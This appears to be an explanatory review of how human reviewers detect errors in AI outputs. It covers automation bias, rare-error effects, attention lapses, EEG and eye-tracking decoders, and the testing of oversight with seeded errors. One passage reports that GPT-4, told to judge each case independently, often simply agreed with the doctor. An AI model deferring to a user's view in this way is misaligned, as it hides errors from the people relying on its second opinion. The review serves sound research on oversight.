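Reviewers, the people assigned to check AI outputs before anyone uses them, work in conditions that make errors easier to miss. They often see the AI's answer before forming their own, they have other work waiting, and they may read a hundred correct outputs before reaching a wrong one. They should still do better than the ordinary users who accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers, because reviewers usually know the subject and know that finding errors is their job.

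Most of the recent trials with professionals have tested doctors. For lawyers and programmers, the evidence is mainly failures that became public. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) mentions a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which it attributes to errors in AI-written code. It also mentions court filings in which a leading law firm cited cases that an AI had invented. These incidents show that checking can fail, but not how often, because nobody counted the errors that the same programmers and lawyers caught.

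### Deferring to the AI's answer

A pharmacist who uses software to check prescriptions can make two kinds of error. If the software wrongly warns that a dose is too high and she lowers it, she makes an error of commission. If it gives no warning about a dangerous combination of drugs and she overlooks the problem, she makes an error of omission. Automation bias can cause both. Errors of omission can also come from complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and complacency and proposes a single model of them, based on attention. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as when an editor checks an AI summary between phone calls.

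Specialists also defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

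People may miss some errors for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of doctors' reliance on a chatbot. They described the trial in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate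 errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

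The doctors still missed errors after taking the course, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, and doctors working alone might have scored below 84.9% too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which did include a baseline, incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

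### Judging first and reading the sources

If seeing the AI's answer first biases reviewers, they could write down their own answer before they look. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared the two orders, with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Of these doctors, 27 used the AI from the start. The other 43 answered first, then pasted their answers into the chat and received a comparison of their opinion with the AI's.

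The doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered before using it scored 82%. The difference was not significant overall, but the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), but this difference was also not significant. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

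This apparent failure is weak evidence about protection against errors, because the researchers had not made the AI's advice faulty. On its own, the AI scored higher than either group of doctors, so deferring to it was usually right. The trial also suggested that reviewers who show the AI an answer and ask for a second opinion may just get agreement. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it often followed the doctor anyway.

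In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 questions on their own first. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

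In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17, even though they had committed to it before seeing CORA's. Because there was no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, it isn't clear whether answering first made physicians less likely to give up a correct answer.

The physicians' opinion of the citations made a large difference. The d′ and c values below, calculated from the study's counts, are rough because the rates for wrong advice come from cases the physician first got right, and the rates for right advice come from cases the physician first got wrong.

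| Physician's view of the citations | Resisted wrong advice | Did not adopt right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 28 of 121 (23.1%) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| None supports the answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 0.99 | −0.91 |

When physicians found no support, they resisted nearly all the wrong advice but also failed to adopt two-thirds of the right advice. The rows differ mostly in the criterion. Relying on citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others, but it can mislead physicians when a source seems to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Kim and colleagues, who did vary whether links appeared, found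 that links modestly improved people's sensitivity.

A low rate of automation bias can simply mean that the AI was rarely wrong, when the rate is calculated over all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure doesn't show that they resisted wrong advice better than Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who gave in to it about a third of the time. Calculated in the same way, the physicians' rate would be 17 of 736, or 2.3%.

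*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot called PreA had assisted the consultation, and did no better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's text. The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it is less informative about errors, because physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The analysis also compared whole sets of notes, in which a few copied mistakes would be hard to see.

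### Warnings from other models

A warning could help reviewers by directing their attention to the outputs that most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 doctors trained in using AI. All had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of these contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

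The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that AI critics, which are models that check another model's output, can help professionals. But the trial changed two things at once, so the improvement may not have come from the traffic light. The trial also used a single score for diagnostic reasoning, so it's unclear whether the doctors got better at distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones or were just less willing to accept any of them.

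A warning raises d′ only if it appears more often on errors than on correct statements. Capital letters in Kamas and colleagues' experiment drew attention to the key word whether or not it was wrong, and mainly lowered people's criterion. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were better at judging answers when the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability. Highlighting doubtful passages in a summary should therefore help only to the extent that the highlighting is accurate.

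Signal detection theory gives an upper limit for the benefit. If a reviewer and a critic make unrelated mistakes, and the reviewer combines the two impressions perfectly, the joint sensitivity is

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

where d′₁ is the reviewer's own sensitivity and d′₂ is the critic's. If both are 1.8, the joint figure is about 2.5. Real gains will probably be smaller. A wrong name that fits the context well may fool both the reviewer and the critic, and reviewers can defer to a critic just as they defer to the model it checks. A green light on a false statement could do the same harm as a citation that seems to support a wrong answer.

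### When errors are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show it.

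*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rarer, people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target, was 1.80 standard deviations higher. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target was present, did not change reliably (0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, so the 1.80 average is probably somewhat too high.

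If the same happens with text, reviewers can become less likely to catch an AI's remaining errors as it gets more accurate. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 statements, 200 of them false, and a better version writes only 20 false ones. An error rate of 2% is realistic for current systems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found hallucinated content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found it in 1.47% of sentences. Suppose also that the reviewer's d′ is 2 with both versions, but the criterion rises from 0 to 0.7 as the reviewer gets used to correct statements.

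| | Older AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 200 | 20 |
| Share of false statements caught | 84% | 62% |
| False statements missed | 32 | 8 |
| True statements rejected | 127 | 44 |

The reviewer is more than twice as likely to miss each remaining error (38% against 16%). Fewer errors get through in total, so the better AI is still safer if nothing else changes. But if the publisher then has it write five times as many statements, the reviewer will miss 38 errors, more than with the older version. The errors may also be subtler, like those Wen and colleagues found after training, in which case d′ would fall too.

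The rise of 0.7 is an assumption chosen for illustration. Some rise is reasonable, because objecting to a statement is more likely to be a mistake when few statements are false. If p is the share of false statements, and a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the criterion that does the least harm is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

With p at 0.02, d′ at 2 and misses and false alarms equally harmful (k = 1), the best criterion is 1.95, and a reviewer who adopts it catches only 17% of the errors. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, as a missed drug error may well be compared with a needless query, the best criterion is 0. Reviewers who try to be right as often as possible will therefore object far too rarely when misses are much more harmful than false alarms.

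Telling people after each response whether they were right makes them more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave this feedback. When there are few targets, the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In two experiments they cite, one on road hazards and one on recognising blood cancer cells, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Shaw and Nave's third experiment found an improvement with feedback, but their chatbot was wrong so often that the feedback gave people frequent reminders to check.

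Reviewers of AI text often never learn which errors they missed, so the effect may be weaker for them than in most laboratory experiments. They may still expect few errors because they have heard that the AI is accurate. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people search images, and the results may differ for reading, although the Moses illusion experiments by Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh are consistent with the effect.

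Researchers have found it hard to counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tested, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only one increased detection of rare targets. In that one, short bursts with common targets and feedback interrupted long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they worked mainly by lowering people's criterion for reporting a target.

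Telling people they have missed more than they really have can have a similar effect. Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct "no target" responses were misses, and participants then found more of the rare targets. In a mammography task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to flag mammograms. An employer who tried this would be deceiving the reviewers and would probably lose their trust when they found out.

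Placing known false statements, called seeded errors, among the outputs raises the share of errors without deceiving anyone about results. Someone would have to add 89 errors to the better AI's 1,000 statements to bring the share of false statements to a tenth. If this brought the criterion back to 0, the reviewer would catch about 17 of the 20 real errors instead of 12, but would also reject about 156 true statements instead of 44. Each additional real error caught would come with about 25 additional false alarms. Someone would also have to make sure all 89 seeded errors were removed before publication.

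That calculation is optimistic, because the criterion may not move that far. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a medical version of the idea and found that inserting catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. This suggests that a second reviewer may be a better use of money. It doesn't show that catch trials are useless to someone who works alone, because double screening is a demanding comparison.

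### Attention that fades

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A similar decline may explain the fatigue that Loth and colleagues tentatively reported among JudgeGPT's participants.

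In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked whether inattention might explain the low-prevalence effect. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials and recorded how often their minds wandered. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. Lapses of attention can look like a shift in criterion, so the apparent conflict between this conclusion and the evidence for such a shift may not be real.

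Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 stops paying attention to a quarter of the statements and accepts them all. The hit rate falls from 84% to 63%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 12%. These rates give a criterion of 0.42, although the reviewer is as willing to object as before when paying attention. The lapses would also lower d′ to about 1.5, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′ across experiments, so lapses probably can't account for the whole effect. Telling reviewers to be stricter won't help much with the errors they miss through lapses, because they aren't paying attention at the time.

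Forced pauses have had mixed results. Slower responses didn't help in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, but Caruso and colleagues cite work by Rich and colleagues in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. This may be because people who nearly always respond "no target" start to press the key by habit. If so, a pause would help a reviewer who clicks "approve" automatically, but not one who reads the statement and finds nothing wrong. Extra time alone does little to reduce deference. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people adopted a chatbot's wrong answers about equally often with and without a time limit. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* likewise gave up correct judgements at the same rate with and without time pressure, though their estimates were further from the truth when they did so under time pressure.

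The remedy for complacency with the longest record is to give people back some of the work. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time prevents complacency. An editor might similarly summarise every tenth document without the AI. The editor would lose the time the AI was supposed to save on those documents, and a finding about operators of automated systems may not hold for people who read.

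### Confidence in one's own checking

Reviewers stop checking when they feel sure, so misplaced certainty can let an error through even if they have time and expertise. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study overwhelmingly agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Their scores had improved too, so some of that confidence was justified. It was much less justified in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where the chatbot made people more confident even though it gave many wrong answers.

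Experience as a reviewer may do little to correct this. The reviewer of the better AI in the example above caught 12 errors and missed 8, but unless someone later reported those 8, the reviewer would seem to have caught every error. Reviewers who rarely find errors may also conclude that there are few to find, when they find so few partly because they miss some.

General warnings about AI do little to correct reviewers' overconfidence in their own checking, because the warnings concern the system's mistakes and not the reviewer's. Everett and colleagues reminded all their doctors that the AI could be wrong. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had spent 20 hours learning about AI's capabilities and how to evaluate its output, and the faulty recommendations still lowered their scores. The traffic light in the later trial marked which recommendations to doubt, but it didn't show doctors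 how many errors they had missed. To find that out, reviewers need feedback on specific misses, ideally from a practice set with enough errors that the feedback doesn't teach them to stop looking.

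## Can brain and eye measurements show whether a reviewer has noticed an error?

A passive brain-computer interface might help find out which errors reviewers miss. This kind of system infers a person's mental state from brain signals they don't deliberately produce. A reviewer would read while wearing electrodes, and a program called a decoder would estimate from the EEG how they were responding to the text.

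Brain and eye measurements might show whether a reviewer is paying attention, whether they have noticed a particular error, or how sure they are of a decision. An editor can read a made-up quotation with full attention and find nothing wrong with it, or notice something odd and still be unsure whether it is an error. Each question has its own candidate measures, and other factors also affect all of those measures.

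| Question | Candidate measures | What else affects them |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reviewer paying attention? | EEG rhythms linked to workload and vigilance, pupil size, where the eyes rest | Difficult text, fatigue, screen brightness |
| Has the reviewer noticed this error? | Brain responses to a word or to a machine's action, rereading | Surprise, unfamiliar words, the task |
| How sure is the reviewer? | Brain responses after the decision, response time | Difficulty, time pressure |

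### Attention and mental effort

When people work hard at a mental task, slow EEG rhythms called theta (about 4 to 7 cycles per second) usually become stronger at the front of the head, while alpha rhythms (8 to 13 cycles per second) become weaker towards the back. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Wicke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decoder could follow these changes while people talked with an AI system. This was a pilot study, with only two people in the workload experiment.

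Each person first alternated between ten seconds of subtraction and ten seconds of rest. The decoder learned to distinguish the two with 67.8% accuracy for one person and 81.0% for the other. The participants then played a ten-round spelling game, in which an AI system gave them words from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism" and judged their spelling. The decoder's estimate of workload rose steadily over the rounds for the first person. For the second, it rose until about the seventh round and then fell, and the overall trend was not statistically significant.

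The rise fits the increasing difficulty of the words, but participants had also been working longer by the later rounds, and longer words take longer to spell aloud. Speaking produces muscle activity that EEG electrodes pick up. The researchers removed signals that their software attributed to muscles and eyes, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

Even a perfect measure of a reviewer's workload wouldn't show what caused it. The reviewer might look busy while struggling with a long sentence, checking a date or worrying about a deadline. In an experiment with 24 people, an AI tutor adjusted its answers to the learner's engagement, as estimated from EEG. Learners were more engaged than with an ordinary chatbot, according to both the EEG measure and their own ratings, but they did not do significantly better on short-term tests of learning. A reviewer could likewise become more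 engaged without catching more errors.

The measures of attention are probably more useful for detecting lapses. If a reviewer stops paying attention to a quarter of the statements, the employer needs to know roughly when it happened, and a decoder can estimate this by averaging the EEG over a minute or more. It can't average over that long to detect the response to a single wrong name, because the response lasts only about a second.

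### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

People's brains respond when they make a mistake, even if nobody points it out. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes a negative deflection, called the error-related negativity, that appears within 100 milliseconds of a wrong answer. A positive one, called the error positivity, follows and peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the answer. Researchers usually study these and similar brain responses, known as error-related potentials, with tasks in which people have to answer so fast that they often press the wrong key and know it at once.

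A reviewer's task is to catch someone else's mistakes. The review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes experiments in which one person watched another do a task. When the performer made an error, the observer's brain produced a negative deflection much like the performer's, with a similar distribution over the scalp. *Learning From the Slips of Others* applied the same approach to automated agents, on the hypothesis that the responses would reflect how much people trust an agent.

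Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested a related response in two other participants, who watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump brought it acceptably closer to a target. Decoders distinguished good jumps from bad ones with accuracies of 67.4% and 64.1%. The task is close to supervising a machine, and the responses are easy to decode because the computer records the moment of every jump.

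The researchers then applied the decoders to a conversation in which an AI system completed sentences with words that ranged from expected to unexpected, as in "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." The decoders produced estimates 50 times a second, and these fluctuated constantly, even when nothing relevant was happening. The same had happened when the decoders were applied continuously to the grid task. The researchers therefore didn't analyse how well the decoders detected unexpected words.

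In the recordings used by *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), 12 people watched a robot do something they did not expect. These recordings have the same advantage as the grid, because the unexpected action happened in plain view and at a known moment. An error in a chatbot's answer has no such moment, since a reader who sees Pasteur's name in place of Fleming's may object on reaching the name, at the end of the sentence, or a minute later when a date seems wrong.

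### Decoding responses to false sentences

In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) tested whether EEG could show that someone had recognised a factual error. A neuroadaptive chatbot would adjust its answers to the user's brain signals, and developers might also use the signals to train language models. The researchers wrote the 160 test sentences themselves instead of using a chatbot's output. The sentences were about everyday facts, half of them true ("The taste of sugar is sweet") and half plainly false ("A baby cat is called a puppy").

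Eighteen people took part. The researchers excluded one who had not followed an instruction and four whose eye-tracking data, needed for another part of the project, were too noisy. The remaining 13 read each sentence one word at a time. The last word, which made the sentence true or false, came after a cross shown for about half a second. Participants then pressed a key for "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".

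The researchers trained a decoder for each person on the average voltage at 64 electrodes in twelve 50-millisecond windows, from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the last word. They used 80% of the person's sentences to calibrate the decoder and kept 20% for a final test. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Data used | Accuracy in calibration | Accuracy in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| All EEG signals | 66% | 62% |
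| Signals attributed to the brain only | 63% | 59% |

The calibration figure of 66% comes from repeatedly training the decoder on part of the calibration data and scoring it on the rest. It was significantly above chance for 12 of the 13 people, or 10 of 13 when the researchers removed signals attributed to eyes, muscles and other sources outside the brain. The test is closer to how an employer would use a decoder, but its average of 62% is imprecise. Each person's test contained only about 30 sentences, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 68%, so the drop from 66% may be partly chance.

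False words produced no N400 effect, but they produced a positive deflection after about 500 milliseconds, like the late positivity after errors that Bohan's participants caught. Gherman and Zander suggest that the N400 was absent because none of their participants were native English speakers. The positivity may partly be a P3b, since the participants were looking for errors.

Participants pressed the left arrow for "correct" and the right arrow for "incorrect", so the decoder might have detected preparation for the key press. A second task provides some evidence against this. The same people pressed the same arrows to agree or disagree with statements about topics such as immigration and gender equality, and a decoder trained on those responses did no better than chance (49%). That decoder should have done better if preparing to press a key were enough to tell the responses apart.

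In that second task, another decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy. But the charged words came at the end of a sentence, after a cross, and the neutral ones came in the middle, so the decoder may have learned to detect position or emphasis instead of morality. A decoder can therefore be accurate without measuring the mental state it was built to measure.

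Gherman and Zander's study can't show whether a decoder would find errors that a reviewer misses. Before training and testing, they removed every sentence that the participant judged wrongly or marked "uncertain". This is reasonable for training a decoder to detect recognition, and it removed only about nine sentences per person. But those sentences included all the missed errors, along with the true sentences that people rejected. Zhu and colleagues did test their decoders on missed hallucinations, and the decoders performed close to chance.

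### When most statements are true

Half of the sentences in Gherman and Zander's study were false, but errors are usually much rarer in what a reviewer reads. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and notices 40 of the errors. A decoder then flags the statements that seem to have produced a response to an error. Suppose the decoder is right 66% of the time, whether or not the reviewer noticed an error, and that a missed error produces the same response as a true statement.

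| Statements | Number | Flagged by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| False, noticed by the reviewer | 40 | 26 |
| False, missed by the reviewer | 10 | 3 |
| True | 950 | 323 |

Of roughly 350 flags, about 30 mark a real error, which is 8%. Flagging statements at random would give 5%.

The flags are even less useful if the reviewer can also press a key to report an error. The reviewer has already reported 40 errors this way, so an employer would want the decoder to find the other ten. If the reviewer wrongly rejected nothing, 960 statements remain, and about 1% of them are false. The decoder flags 326 of these, and about 1% of the flagged statements are false too, so rechecking them would find no more errors than rechecking 326 of the remaining statements chosen at random.

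A higher cut-off would reduce the number of flags. An accuracy of 66% on both kinds of statement corresponds to a d′ of 0.82, on the usual assumption that the decoder's scores for each kind follow bell curves of equal width. If the employer raised the cut-off until the decoder flagged only 5% of the true statements, the decoder would flag about 48 true statements and only 8 of the 40 noticed errors. Fewer than one flag in six would then be correct.

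The decoder would have to be about 96% accurate for half of its flags to mark real errors. Even then, it would flag fewer than one of the ten missed errors on average. A decoder that detected noticing perfectly would flag the 40 errors the reviewer had noticed and nothing else. A decoder can reveal missed errors only if the reviewer's brain responds to them differently than to true statements, and the evidence that this happens with factual errors is weak.

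### How sure the reviewer is

A reviewer who approves a false statement may have doubts about it, and a measure of doubt could show which approvals to recheck. The leading candidate is a brain signal called the error positivity. In Boldt and Yeung (2015), *Shared Neural Markers of Decision Confidence and Error Detection*, people judged which of two displays contained more dots and then rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The less confident they were, the larger the error positivity after their answer, whether or not the answer was right. The signal therefore seems to vary by degrees instead of just marking a decision as right or wrong.

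Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025), in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks*, tested whether this signal carries over from one kind of decision to another. If it does, a reviewer might calibrate a decoder on a simple task and use it for real work. First, 21 people made quick judgements about dots, with no mention of confidence. A decoder learned to tell each person's wrong answers from right ones using the EEG from 250 to 350 milliseconds after each answer. The same people then judged which of two tones was higher, without time pressure, and rated their confidence.

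The decoder trained on the dot task also separated right from wrong answers in the tone task better than chance, about half a second after the answer. At about the same time, its estimates predicted people's confidence when they believed they were right. This is good evidence that the two tasks share a signal, because the decoder was not trained on any tone data.

The results for unnoticed errors are less encouraging. For 77% of the wrong answers about tones, people's confidence was somewhere between guessing and being certain they were right. After wrong answers, the decoder's estimated probability of an error never rose significantly above 0.5. It succeeded mainly by giving low error probabilities to right answers. The correlation with confidence was also not significant when the researchers analysed only right answers, though they had fewer of these to analyse.

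The correlation came mostly from the half of the participants whose confidence ratings better predicted whether they were right. If the same is true of reviewers, the signal will be weakest in the people an employer would most want it for, those who are bad at judging their own work.

Researchers also disagree about whether the link between the error positivity and confidence is real. They measure voltage after an answer relative to a baseline, often the period just before the answer. If the brain is still responding to the stimulus during that period, and the response is larger when people are confident, subtracting the baseline will create a false difference afterwards. Davidson and colleagues argue that such a difference should last for the rest of the recorded period, whereas the one they found was brief. They also got similar results with a baseline from before the stimulus. This answers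 the objection fairly well for their experiment.

*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* reports, in line with earlier studies, that the error positivity is larger after errors people notice than after errors they don't. A decoder might therefore detect when a reviewer clicks "approve" and immediately realizes it was a mistake. It would probably miss a reviewer who approves a false statement, such as that Pasteur discovered penicillin, without noticing the error.

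### Reviewing an AI system's targets

The strongest claim that brain signals can expose errors people miss comes from a preprint by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*. In virtual reality, 17 people looked down from a simulated drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. An AI system marked the objects it classified as targets in red and the others in blue, and participants knew that it could be wrong. They had 2.5 seconds to answer and then rated their confidence. The main results come from the blocks that simulated night, which made the objects harder to see.

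The researchers trained a decoder for each participant to predict whether a decision would be correct, using the EEG from around the time the coloured mark appeared. The participants had worked alone, so the researchers then combined their data into imaginary teams of eight and compared ways of reaching a team decision.

| How the team decided | All trials | AI's mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
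| Answers weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Decoders' outputs | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Stated confidence and decoders combined | 93.3% | 63.2% |

Across all trials, the decoders did about as well as asking people how confident they were, and combining the two helped slightly. When the AI was wrong, the decoders seemed to do much better than the people whose brain data they used. Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual part of the brain still recognised the target correctly after the AI had misled the person.

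The advantage is probably smaller than it looks. After training each decoder, the researchers apparently tested it on all of that person's trials, including those it was trained on, where it can do well by fitting their peculiarities. The very small p-values don't make the advantage more credible, because they come from 24,310 overlapping teams made up of the same 17 people. The published percentages also imply that the AI's mark was wrong on about 17% of trials, or about 26 of the 150 at night, so the striking comparison rests on few objects.

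The colours of the marks also weaken the evidence for a correct visual signal. When the AI was wrong, every target had a blue mark and every other object had a red one, so any difference in the brain's response to targets and other objects on those trials may have been partly a response to colour.

A better test would use new trials from the same people, with marks that don't differ in colour. Even if that test confirmed the result, the result might not apply to text. The drone operators could see the evidence, so their brains could register the object's shape whatever the AI had said, whereas someone reading a false dissertation title sees only the title.

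### Reading at a normal pace

Gherman and Zander's display made decoding much easier than it would be during normal reading. An eight-word sentence took about eight seconds to appear, whereas most adults would read it in about two. In normal reading, the eyes rest on a word for roughly 0.25 seconds and then jump, so the brain's response to one word, which may last 0.8 seconds, overlaps with its responses to the next few. Each eye movement also adds a voltage to the recording that can be larger than the brain's response.

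An eye tracker, which uses a camera to record where a person is looking, could help by showing when the reader reached each word. In one experiment, 11 adults read short paragraphs while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. Decoders that used both measurements identified confusion with an average accuracy of 77.3%, better than decoders that used only one. This suggests that decoding can work with connected text. But a reviewer who accepts a fluent error isn't usually confused by it, so a decoder of confusion may flag a difficult true passage and miss the error about Pasteur.

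*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many systems based on error-related potentials need calibration for each user. Gherman and Zander add that current systems also need lengthy calibration for each task and type of electrode. The whole session in their study, including three tasks and breaks, lasted about three and a half hours. Individual calibration may become less necessary, since some decoders, including Zhu and colleagues', have worked on people they were not trained on. But this doesn't solve the problem of missed errors.

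### What simpler measures already show

A key press is a more direct measure of noticing than EEG. If a reviewer presses "error" and identifies Pasteur as the wrong name, researchers don't have to infer from a late positivity that the reviewer noticed something. Asking how sure the reviewer is takes a few more seconds. Confidence ratings are often poor, as they were when the AI misled Baker and colleagues' participants, but Beucler and colleagues found that ratings showed some doubt even in people who fell for the Moses illusion.

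Computers can also record behaviour without extra equipment. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on a source answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) found in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* that a brain signal after a decision predicted whether people would ask for more evidence. For a reviewer, asking for more evidence often means opening a source. The click is easier to record than the brain signal that precedes it, and it probably matters more to the employer.

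An eye tracker, unlike a log of clicks, can show whether a reviewer looked at a quotation before approving the paragraph that contains it. A reviewer who didn't look at the quotation almost certainly didn't check it. Looking at the quotation is much weaker evidence of checking. Erickson and Mattson's participants read the question about Moses aloud and still missed the wrong name. Rereading is also ambiguous, because people go back to a word when it seems suspicious, when it is rare, or when the sentence is badly written.

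The same camera can record pupil size, but pupil size is harder to interpret. *Error Awareness*, a collection of research on how people notice their own errors, lists pupil diameter, skin conductance and heart rate among the bodily signs of error processing. It leaves open whether these changes help people become aware of an error or result from that awareness. Pupils also widen with mental effort and narrow in bright light, so scrolling from a dark picture to a white page could change their size more than a false date does.

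Brain recordings could still help when a reviewer notices an error but doesn't report it. An editor who doubts a quotation an hour before a deadline may approve it anyway, and the log will record an ordinary approval. A decoder might detect the doubt if it worked at normal reading speed and produced few false alarms, but no study here has demonstrated this. Using one would also mean recording employees' brain activity to find out what they had chosen not to say. A button that lets the editor mark the quotation as doubtful without holding up the page would probably collect more of these doubts, and the editor could explain what was wrong.

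## How should human oversight of AI outputs be tested?

The most direct way to test human oversight is to give reviewers AI outputs that contain known errors and count how many they catch. A company can miss most of its AI system's mistakes even if it has a button for marking doubtful passages, a training course and a written policy, though all three may help.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to oversight. They propose analysing it with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell errors from correct outputs from how readily they report an error. Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either.

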